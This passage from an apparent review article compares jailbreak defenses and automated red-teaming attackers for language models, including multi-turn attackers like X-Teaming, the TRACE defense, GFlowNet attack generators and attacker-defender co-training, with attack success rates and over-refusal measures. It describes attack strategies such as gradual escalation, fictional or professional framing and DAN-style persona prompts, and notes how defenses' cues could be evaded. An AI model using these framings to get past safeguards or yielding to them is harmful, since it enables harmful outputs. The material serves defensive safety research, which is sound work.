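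Neither dataset gave consistent protection against single-turn attacks. On the adversarial prompts of WildGuard, a safety benchmark, Llama's rate of harmful responses was 25.8% at baseline, 27.3% with SafeMTData and 23.7% with XGuard-Train. On Jailbreak Trigger, a collection of 13 attacks, XGuard-Train raised Llama's rate from 10.0% to 18.0% but lowered Qwen's from 8.75% to 5.5%. SafeMTData changed neither rate.

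Over-refusal is harder to judge from these experiments. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many of which look unsafe, and 200 unsafe ones, but Rahman and colleagues report a single error rate that combines refusals of safe prompts with answers to unsafe ones. On Llama, this rate rose from 24.0% to 28.7% with SafeMTData and to 28.0% with XGuard-Train. On Qwen, it rose from 34.9% to 36.2% with SafeMTData but fell to 27.8% with XGuard-Train. SafeMTData did clearer harm to Qwen's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which fell from 70% to 33%, compared with 63% for XGuard-Train.

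### Why conversations are harder to cover

A single-turn attack contains its whole strategy in one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads it over several, and many different strategies can begin the same way. For example, a question about the history of a famous fraud could lead to a request for a film scene, for training material for bank staff, or for increasingly detailed explanations of the method. A model cannot sensibly refuse the first question, because it is harmless and most people who ask it want nothing more. The model has to recognise the attack from the later turns, which differ from strategy to strategy.

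The number of possible conversations grows quickly with the number of turns. If an attacker can continue in three ways at each of five turns, there are 3^5, or 243, possible conversations. Many would use the same strategy, so this figure overstates the variety. But XGuard-Train has only two to five plans per request, so a model trained on it must still generalise to most of the paths an attacker could take.

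The target's replies also affect the path of a conversation. The XGuard-Train conversations contain replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. A model trained on them will sometimes reply differently, and X-Teaming will then send a different next message. Training therefore changes which conversations the model will face, even when the attacker and its plan stay the same.

More plans and more turns both helped X-Teaming against the Llama 3 model trained on SafeMTData. With the optimizer switched off, its ASR rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. The extra tries are enough to explain this rise. If each set of ten plans independently succeeded 70.7% of the time, four sets would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.707)^4 of the time, or 99.3%. Rahman and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that success requires varied strategies. The effect of length is stronger evidence that the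 conversation's path matters. With ten plans in each case, the ASR was 19.5% when conversations stopped after two turns and 92.7% when they could run to eight.

### TRACE, a defense that assesses the whole conversation

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tried to teach a model to recognise where a conversation is heading. Before each reply, the model writes a hidden assessment of everything said so far. It first lists any of 11 manipulation cues it finds, such as gradual escalation, a claim of authority or a fictional frame. It then argues for a benign and an adversarial reading of the user's intent, and scores each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives a risk score from 1 to 5 and chooses the matching action: a full answer for 1 or 2, a limited answer for 3, and a refusal for 4 or 5.

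Miah and colleagues trained the main version from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in these steps:

1. They ran five attackers (X-Teaming, ActorAttack, Crescendo, Chain-of-Attacks and ICON) to collect 4,000 adversarial conversations. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that touch on sensitive topics for harmless reasons.
2. They cut each conversation at every user turn, so that the model would also learn from unfinished attacks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the assessment for each piece. Where the assessment called for a refusal, they replaced the original reply with one.
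3. They trained the model to reproduce the assessments and replies on 12,500 of these pieces.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning on another 5,700. For each piece, the model wrote eight responses, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight.

The last step gave a weight of 0.3 to the risk score, 0.2 to the cues and 0.5 to a component that mostly measured whether the reply suited the correct action. It penalized a risk score that was one point too low twice as much as one that was one point too high, which on its own would encourage refusals. To counter this, Miah and colleagues gave refusing a harmless request the same maximum penalty as giving a harmful answer.

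TRACE was tested on 120 behaviors kept out of training, using the five training attackers and two others, FITD and AMA. FITD starts with small requests and escalates, while AMA builds up an analogy and switches to the harmful subject at the end. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviors on which an attack succeeded, for the undefended model and three defenses. One of the defenses, NBF, is a filter that learns a boundary between safe and unsafe conversations. "T" marks an attacker that contributed to a defense's training data.

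| Attacker | Undefended | XGuard-Train | NBF | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% T | 85.8% | 20.8% T |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 7.5% T | 4.2% T |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 60.0% T | 14.2% T |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 79.2% | 87.4% | 21.7% T |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 1.7% T |
| FITD | 80.8% | 37.5% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |

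TRACE reduced average ASR by 84% for the five training attackers and by 70% for the two held-out attackers. FITD is only partly a held-out test, because Crescendo also escalates gradually and Miah and colleagues cite the FITD paper as a basis for their escalation cue. AMA is probably less familiar, and TRACE reduced its ASR by 60%, the smallest reduction of the seven. When Miah and colleagues applied the same training to Qwen3-8B, AMA again had the smallest reduction, from 31.7% to 19.2%.

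The other defenses in the cross-attack test fit the pattern less neatly. NBF learned from ActorAttack and, like SafeMTData, protected well against it but hardly at all against X-Teaming. However, NBF did poorly against Crescendo, even though Crescendo was in its training data, and very well against ICON, which was not. The model trained on XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's ASR by 57%, as in the original test, but X-Teaming's by only 36%. Miah and colleagues trained this model themselves and used a newer attacker model, which may explain the difference. X-Teaming may also be hard to defend against with stored conversations because it writes new plans for every goal. Other papers have also used X-Teaming as a test, including the one that introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains an attacker and a defender together.

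TRACE achieved its results while still answering harmless prompts. On PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless prompts that models often refuse, it fully answered 93.0%, compared with 93.2% for the undefended model and 83.3% for the one trained on XGuard-Train. STAIR, a reasoning defense trained without multi-turn jailbreaks, nearly matched TRACE against AMA, with an ASR of 20.0%, but it fully answered only 44.1% of the harmless prompts.

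Miah and colleagues also tested TRACE against AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attacker that discovers strategies by itself. AutoDAN-Turbo had up to ten attempts per behavior, and its ASR fell from 90.8% to 38.3% on Llama and from 95.8% to 16.7% on Qwen3-8B. The average number of attempts rose from 3.5 to 8.0 on Llama and from 3.4 to 9.2 on Qwen. These averages appear to count each behavior for which every attempt failed as ten attempts, so they understate how many attempts a jailbreak would take.

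Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the 11 cues could design conversations to avoid them. The search attack on MELON became more successful once Nasr and colleagues described the defense to it, and the same could happen with TRACE.

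## Cross-attack tests of models tuned on diverse generated attacks

Other researchers have run the same kind of cross-attack test with attackers that differ mainly in how widely they search. Most of these attackers send one short message, so comparing several at once takes little compute.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Let R(x) be the harmfulness score, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives to the reply to prompt x from the model under attack (the victim). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the attacker to maximize its average score, and researchers have measured a loss of diversity under GRPO, a common method of this kind.

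A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim. It should write every prompt with a probability that depends on the prompt's score:

p(x) ∝ R(x)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is a positive number that controls how much more often the attacker generates high-scoring prompts. With β at 1, a prompt that scores twice as high should appear twice as often. As β approaches 0, the attacker comes closer to generating only the highest-scoring prompt.

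Suppose there are three possible prompts, each using a different strategy, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. An attacker that maximises reward writes the first prompt every time. A GFlowNet with β at 1 writes the three prompts 39%, 35% and 26% of the time. With β at 0.1, a typical setting, the shares are 75%, 23% and 1%. The weakest strategy is then rare, but it can still end up in a defense's training data.

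In practice, the formula also includes the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the prompt, which keeps the attacker from writing gibberish. Leaving that factor out, the training loss for one prompt is

(log Z + log p(x) − (1/β) log R(x))²

Z is the sum of R(x)^(1/β) over all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, so training estimates it. The loss is zero for every prompt only if the attacker writes each one as often as the formula requires. An attacker that repeats a successful prompt too often therefore has a nonzero loss, however well the prompt works.

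Developers who train attackers with reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for straying from the original language model. The ideal attacker under that penalty also gives every prompt some probability, which reduces the contrast with GFlowNets. According to Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) in *Active Attacks*, the practical advantage of GFlowNets is that they can learn from a store of earlier prompts, which makes the attacker less likely to forget them.

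### The first safety-tuning test

To compare attackers, researchers generate a set of prompts with each one, usually 1,024. They make one copy of the victim model per attacker and train it to refuse that attacker's prompts. Then they run every attacker against every copy. The attack success rate (ASR) in these tests is the share of prompts that get a harmful reply.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test. They trained a small attacker, GPT-2, as a GFlowNet and saved the prompts that scored well. Then they reset the attacker to its original state and trained it to imitate all the saved prompts equally. This second stage raised its attack success rate (ASR) against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, from 11.6% to 85.2%, averaged over five runs and judged by Meta's Llama Guard classifier.

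One of the rival attackers used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. It reached an ASR of 98.5% on the original Gemma, but with almost the same prompt every time. After Gemma was safety-tuned on any of the datasets, this attacker's ASR was 0%. But the two-stage GFlowNet attacker's ASR was between 81% and 92% on every copy tuned on another attacker's prompts, including 81.1% on the copy tuned on REINFORCE's. It was 3.75% on the copy tuned on the GFlowNet attacker's own prompts.

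Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that safety tuning needs diverse attacks, but none of the rival attackers was both effective and varied. Apart from REINFORCE, they all had ASRs below 20% on the untuned Gemma, and one never succeeded. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of having many attacks that work. On the copy of Gemma listed for the attacker that never succeeded, both GFlowNet attackers have exactly the same ASR as on the untuned Gemma, so those entries may not describe a separately tuned model.

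### Active Attacks

A year later, Yun and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2024 study, reported that the GFlowNet attacker produced a narrow range of prompts. Its sample prompts against one victim model were nearly all requests to find out where someone lives. The formula describes what a perfectly trained attacker would write, but a real attacker learns only from prompts it has tried, so its range can still narrow.

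Their remedy, Active Attacks, pauses the attacker's training every 1,000 steps to tune the victim to refuse the prompts collected so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. Each time, they also reset the attacker to its original state and empty its store of prompts. At the end, they train a final attacker on the successful prompts from all rounds. The repeated tuning adds about 6% to the training time.

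The test used four victim models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a newer version of Llama Guard as judge, and three runs per attacker. The table gives the average ASR over the four victim models, converted from the paper's defense rates. "PPO + Novelty" is a reinforcement-learning attacker that gets a bonus for prompts that differ from its earlier ones.

| Victim tuned on prompts from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO + Novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
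|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO + Novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each row shows how well one dataset protects the victim against different attackers. The REINFORCE row runs from 0% against REINFORCE itself to 55.0% against Active Attacks, so that dataset protects narrowly. Each column shows how hard one attacker is to stop, compared with its ASR on the untuned victims. In the four in-distribution tests, where an attacker is tested on the copy tuned on its own prompts, ASR is 2.1% or below, so a developer who looked only at those tests would think all four datasets worked about equally well.

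All four attackers succeed with more than 80% of their prompts on the untuned victims, so this test avoids the main weakness of the 2024 one. Active Attacks is weaker than the older GFlowNet attacker on the untuned victims, at 88.8% against 96.6%, so its advantage on the tuned copies must come from prompts that the other datasets do not cover. The attackers also had the same number of tries during training.

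The paper's headline figures come from one victim model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Active Attacks had an ASR of 31.28% against the copy tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet attacker had an ASR of 0.07% against the copy tuned on Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues call this a relative gain of more than 400 times. That ratio means little, because 0.07% of the 3,072 prompts in three runs is about two prompts, and one more or fewer would change the ratio drastically. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 25.52 percentage points between runs. The advantage of Active Attacks is more reliable than its size, since its ASR was between 24% and 31% against the GFlowNet-tuned copies of all four victims, while the GFlowNet attacker never exceeded 0.7% against the copies tuned on Active Attacks.

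### Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, look for the cause of the narrowness in the training method. They argue that a poor estimate of Z makes training unstable and can push the attacker towards a few prompts with high scores. Their loss compares two prompts, x₁ and x₂, instead:

(log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. The loss is zero for all pairs only if p(x) is proportional to R(x), as in the original method with β set to 1. Training skips pairs whose scores are close together, because the judge's scores are noisy. A filter replaces the language-model probability in the reward and rejects any prompt whose least likely words are too improbable.

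To measure variety, they group successful prompts by meaning and count the groups. The older loss with the older reward produced 14 groups. The new filter raised this to 67, comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring close scores raised it to 121. About half the gain came from the filter alone. Two simpler ways of avoiding the estimate of Z did about as well as comparing pairs, with 106 and 110 groups.

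Their cross-attack test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the victim, Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge, and 1,024 prompts per attacker in each of three trials. A prompt counted as successful if its five replies scored above 0.5 on average. Two of the rival attackers work quite differently from a GFlowNet. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of preset topics and styles with prompts, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger model that reasons before writing long scenarios.

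| Victim tuned on prompts from | GFlowNet attacks | Rainbow Teaming attacks | Jailbreak-R1 attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 93.75% | 66.11% | 7.36% | 92.55% |
| GFlowNet | 4.69% | 0.33% | 2.96% | 22.53% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.13% | 1.76% | 4.82% | 83.24% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.86% | 0.46% | 0.26% | 56.25% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% | 0.23% | 0.55% | 0.75% |

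Stable-GFlowNet succeeded with 22.53% of its prompts against the victim tuned on the older GFlowNet's attacks. The older attacker succeeded with only 0.03% of its prompts, about one in 3,072, against the victim tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. The two attackers were almost equally strong against the untuned victim, so strength again does not explain the difference. Variety probably explains it, because Stable-GFlowNet's successful prompts formed 134 groups and the older attacker's formed only about 18.

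The comparisons with Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 are less fair. When an attacker had few successful prompts, Kwon and colleagues repeated them until the training set held about 900, so the victim was trained on the same few examples many times. They also did not retrain Jailbreak-R1 for this victim. Rainbow Teaming's 66.11% is doubtful too, since another table in the paper lists only 38 successful prompts out of 1,024, or about 4%.

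Kwon and colleagues may also have trained the older GFlowNet less than its designers did. They report the time for a run of 400 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000. But a third group's attacks were also narrow. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), a study of attacks in Turkish and English, reported high success rates but also high similarity between the prompts.

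### What the asymmetry shows

If two attackers wrote different kinds of prompts, each should do well against the copy of the model tuned on the other's prompts, as X-Teaming and ActorAttack roughly did. Here the newer attacker gets past the copy tuned on the older one's prompts, but the reverse hardly ever happens. The simplest explanation is that the newer attacker's prompts cover nearly everything the older one's do, and more. This is a good reason for a developer choosing between the two to train on the newer attacker's prompts.

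These results don't show that the newer attacker covers most of what other attackers might try. The two-stage GFlowNet attacker was the broad one in 2024, when models tuned on any of the other datasets failed against it, but the same kind of attacker was the narrow one in 2025. A model tuned on Active Attacks, whose row is near zero, could do just as poorly against a broader attacker. Stable-GFlowNet was an obvious candidate, but Kwon and colleagues did not include Active Attacks in their test, though they discuss it and follow much of its set-up. In all three studies, the researchers' own attacker did best.

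The attackers are also closely related. In the 2025 and 2026 tests, most of them started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the GFlowNet attackers first trained on the same two lists of harmful requests. In the test of Active Attacks, prompts had at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the victim's replies at most 30, so the judge could not have detected a reply that would have become harmful only later.

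Much of the variety is in the topic of the requests rather than the strategy. Yun and colleagues measure variety partly by the kind of harm, such as violence or privacy, and their examples for Active Attacks cover six of the judge's 11 categories. Most of these examples are plain questions or instructions, without role play or gradual escalation. A victim model that has learned to refuse questions about home addresses may fail on questions about violence because its training included no refusals on that topic, not because the strategy is new.

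Jailbreak-R1 comes closest to a test of another strategy, because its long scenarios look quite unlike the short requests. Tuning the victim on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts cut Jailbreak-R1's ASR from 7.36% to 0.55%, while tuning on the older GFlowNet's prompts cut it to 2.96%. Broader training data therefore seems to help against a different style of attack. But Jailbreak-R1 rarely succeeded even against the untuned victim, so it could reveal only a small part of any remaining weakness.

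Over-refusal could explain some of the very low figures. Yun and colleagues list as a successful attack an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the judge had classed as specialised advice. Their method trains the victim model to refuse such questions. They report that the tuned model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, and Kwon and colleagues report almost no change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This kind of training would do the most damage on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, but neither paper reports how often the tuned models refuse them.

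All the attackers in these tables are single-turn, while most of the successful jailbreaks by Scale AI's red teamers took multiple turns. Kwon and colleagues say their method still needs testing against multi-turn attacks, so we can infer little from these results about how a tuned model would fare against people or multi-turn attackers.

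## Training attacker and defender together: AdvGRPO and its narrowing attacker

Active Attacks repeatedly tunes the victim to push the attacker towards new prompts, but it only produces prompts for training a defense later. In co-training, developers alternate between updating an attacker and a defender, and they keep the defender. Whenever the defender learns to resist the current attacks, the attacker should have to find others, so the defender keeps meeting new attacks that nobody had to choose. This works only if the attacker keeps finding new strategies instead of narrowing to a few that already work, a failure called mode collapse.

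### How GRPO updates the attacker

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tried co-training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They work at Microsoft and call their system AdvGRPO. One GRPO update of the attacker has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, eight in AdvGRPO's single-turn training.
2. The defender replies to each attack, and a judge scores the replies. Call the score for attack i rᵢ.
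3. The training program computes each attack's advantage, which compares its score with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The program changes the attacker's parameters so that attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and attacks with a negative advantage become less likely.

The last step works token by token. Let ρ be the probability the updated attacker gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave to that token when it wrote the attack. Training maximises the smaller of these two quantities:

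ρ × A and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a token in a successful attack has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the training objective, which keeps each update small. Training also includes the usual penalty for straying from the original language model.

Suppose the score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table shows two invented groups of eight attacks, one from early in training and one from late.

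| Stage | Strategy | Attacks | Successes | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fiction | 4 | 2 | +2.31 |
| Early | Change of format | 3 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Early | Claimed authority | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Late | Fiction | 7 | 7 | +2.65 |
| Late | Change of format | 1 | 0 | −2.65 |

In the early group, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The attacker therefore becomes more likely to use fiction, even though half of the fiction attacks failed. It becomes less likely to claim authority after a single failed try. That strategy might work a third of the time, but the attacker is now less likely to try it again and find out.

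In the late group, each success has an advantage of only 0.38, while the one failure has −2.65, so the update mostly makes the failed alternative less likely. If all eight attacks succeed, the standard deviation is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, whether it contains eight different strategies or eight copies of one attack.

GRPO gives two strategies that succeed equally often the same advantage on average, so it does not inherently favor repetition. But groups are small, so chance can make one strategy more common, and a success-only reward does nothing to bring the other back. Co-training can correct this, because fiction will lose its advantage if the defender learns to resist it. That helps only if the attacker still tries other strategies often enough for one of them to succeed.

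### AdvGRPO's results

Bullwinkel and colleagues based the attacker's reward on two scores rather than on success alone. For the main score, a GPT-4.1 judge rated each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted the harmful goal (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The score was a(c + d)/200, so a reply that missed the goal scored zero. The second score, with half the weight, rewarded the attacker for writing a coherent prompt that stayed on the goal and followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. They normalised the two scores separately before adding them, so that a score with little variation would still count.

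Neither score rewarded an attack for differing from the others, and the second favored repeating one approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that giving the attacker several sets of instructions might make its attacks more varied, but they did not test this.

AdvGRPO first trained the attacker alone, because a defender that starts against an untrained attacker wins too easily. Training then alternated between the attacker and the defender, ten steps each, for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's training requests were harmful, and its reward on those was one minus the attack's main score. The other half were harmless, and the defender earned a reward for relevant, detailed answers, so one that refused everything would do badly.

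The defender was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the attackers were the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured as the share of prompts that got a harmful reply, on four benchmarks of fixed prompts. WildGuardTest contains both plain and disguised requests. WildJailbreak's prompts combine tactics that researchers collected from real conversations. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is an older collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules.

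| Defender | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 23.7% | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Co-trained with the 7B attacker | 2.0% | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| Co-trained with the 14B attacker | 1.7% | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

Co-training with the 14B attacker cut ASR by 93% on WildGuardTest and by 75% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the narrow range of attacks "may explain" the result on DAN, but they did not test this. A test would need two defenders trained in the same way, one against a narrow attacker and one against a varied attacker of similar strength. They also measured variety only in attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, not in the co-trained ones.

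The comparison between the two attackers fits their explanation. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one lowered ASR by 10.5 percentage points on WildJailbreak but by only 1.7 on DAN, as one would expect if both attackers lacked the strategies DAN uses. But each figure comes from a single co-training run, and when Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the 14B training with three random seeds, the DAN result had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Attacker strength may also matter for DAN, since skipping the attacker's initial training raised the average ASR on DAN across three seeds from 22.9% to 29.4%, though the spread was about as large as the difference.

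The explanation fits WildJailbreak less well. The attacker did not write those prompts either, and they use many tactics, yet ASR on them fell by three quarters. They may resemble the attacker's output more closely than the DAN prompts do, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure this. The defender ended up almost as vulnerable to WildJailbreak (21.2% ASR) as to DAN (24.0%), although ASR on DAN fell much less.

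AdvGRPO's final defender is the version from the point at which the attacker's reward levelled off, because its developers thought further training would only risk overfitting the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

Over-refusal probably explains little of the improvement. The defender co-trained with the 14B attacker answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 95.6% before co-training. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts written to look like attacks, the share it answered fell more, from 99.2% to 88.8%.

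### Remedies that varied the wording

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker varied. Both act on the entropy of its next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that the attacker generates v next. Entropy is zero if one token has probability 1 and high if many tokens are about equally likely. The attacker's entropy fell steadily during GRPO training.

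One remedy was an entropy bonus inspired by PISmith, the prompt-injection attacker whose defense was weaker in He and colleagues' comparison. The bonus applied only to the first five tokens of an attack, where Bullwinkel and colleagues expected the attacker to settle on a strategy, and it grew when the attacker was doing badly. It was hard to tune, since a maximum weight of 0.1 maintained entropy but 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales the parts of each update that raise entropy and the parts that lower it so that their effects on entropy cancel out.

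They compared three 14B attackers, each trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. Each attacker wrote eight attacks per test goal. Attack success rate (ASR) appears to be the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average difference in meaning between attacks on one goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

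OPEFO hardly changed the attacks. They almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel, as they did with no remedy. The entropy bonus lowered ASR by about ten percentage points and added documentaries, training courses and security consultants to the attacker's scenarios. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider these changes superficial because every version still put the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario.

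Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. An attacker can raise it by varying the hero's name, or by switching between "thriller" and "crime novel", without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the reward, which favors whatever framing works reliably, and that a remedy probably has to reward differences in strategy or meaning directly. They also propose adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training and using several different defenders.

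Whether a documentary and a thriller count as different strategies depends on the defender. A model that has learned to refuse one might still accept the other, in which case even superficial variety would help training. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train a defender on the more varied attacks, so their experiment does not test this.

### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had already co-trained two separate models, an attacker and a defender. In their system, AdvGame, the two models learn at the same time instead of taking turns. They argue that the models should not have exactly opposite rewards, because their aims differ. AdvGame trains on judgments of which of two outputs is better, instead of a score for each output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the AdvGame team chose this method after finding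 GRPO unstable.

With the same base defender and a 7B attacker, AdvGame reached an ASR of 10.3% on DAN and 8.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 24.0% and 21.2% for AdvGRPO. Co-training need not, then, leave a model as exposed to DAN as AdvGRPO did. The two systems differ in too many ways to say whether AdvGame's attacks were more varied or its defender learned more from them. Simultaneous updates do not seem to explain the gap. When Bullwinkel and colleagues had their models take turns after every step, ASR on DAN rose from 22.9% to 28.2%, though this difference is also within the variation between runs.

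*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for co-training. In its system, Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender, or a harmless one to provoke a needless refusal, and the defender replies. In both roles, the model reasons privately before writing. A judge then rewards one role and penalises the other by the same amount, with small extra rewards for keeping to the format and for preserving the original request's intent.

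Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own behavior, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could win every time by sending only that prompt. But the defender could avoid losing by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

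The proof assumes that the attacker could switch to any prompt that works. A real attacker learns only from prompts it has tried, and one that has collapsed to a few strategies may never write the prompt that would beat the defender. Training can then stabilize without reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem also relies on the judge to determine what is safe.

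Their experiments give the claim some support. They compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. The effective number of strategies, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

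Liu and colleagues also tested the defender against attackers that had no part in its training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Self-RedTeam lowered PAIR's ASR from 30.5% to 18.5%, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by recombining successful ones, from 55.5% to 33.6%. Against the multi-turn attacker X-Teaming, ASR fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four behaviors out of the 50 tested. They take these results to mean that self-play teaches general defensive patterns instead of resistance to particular attack formats. The PAIR and AutoDAN results support this, but the X-Teaming result is little evidence that the gains extend to multi-turn attacks.

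To test whether the changing attacker was responsible, they also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks. Some versions of each method, including the one they call Self-RedTeam, mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general quality. The next table shows their results on DAN beside those that Bullwinkel and colleagues list. Every defender started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reported by | Training | ASR on DAN | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
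|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 24.0% | 93.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | AdvGame | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | None | 39.0% | 94.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 22.2% | 96.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed attacks, with ordinary conversations | 21.4% | 95.5% |
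| Liu and colleagues | Self-play alone | 5.8% | 96.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed attacks alone | 12.4% | 96.0% |

The two papers give nearly the same figures for the original model but not for Self-RedTeam. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their figures for both rival systems from the AdvGame paper, whose Self-RedTeam model may come from an earlier version of the method or a different training run. By Liu and colleagues' own figures, Self-RedTeam does slightly better on DAN than AdvGRPO.

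In the version that Liu and colleagues recommend, self-play did no better on DAN than training on fixed attacks, with an ASR of 22.2% against 21.4%. Their 14B model gave a similar result, with 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for fixed attacks. When the ordinary conversations were left out of training, self-play reached 5.8%, the lowest ASR on DAN in the table, against 12.4% for fixed attacks. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it follows instructions, then fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. Self-play can therefore improve resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks, but here its advantage on DAN disappeared once training also preserved the model's general quality.

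Some of AdvGame's robustness on DAN may be over-refusal, because it answered 81.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts while AdvGRPO answered 93.6%. On the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, though, AdvGame answered more, 94.4% against AdvGRPO's 88.8%.

### Measuring the narrowing

Tava, also at Microsoft, tried to reproduce the narrowing with a simpler system. His attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that he trained to prefer refusals over the harmful answers it had given. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and was rewarded only for success. Its instructions contained no strategies or examples, so they didn't restrict it to one approach.

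To track variety, he defined attack diversity retention (ADR). After each update of the attacker, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 development goals, which he kept out of its training. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the distance between two lists shows how much two attacks differ. With d_b(u) as the average distance between pairs of attacks on goal b after update u,

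ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Both sums run over the goals, and update 0 is the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means the attacks on each goal are as spread out as they were at the start. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over 24 updates, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

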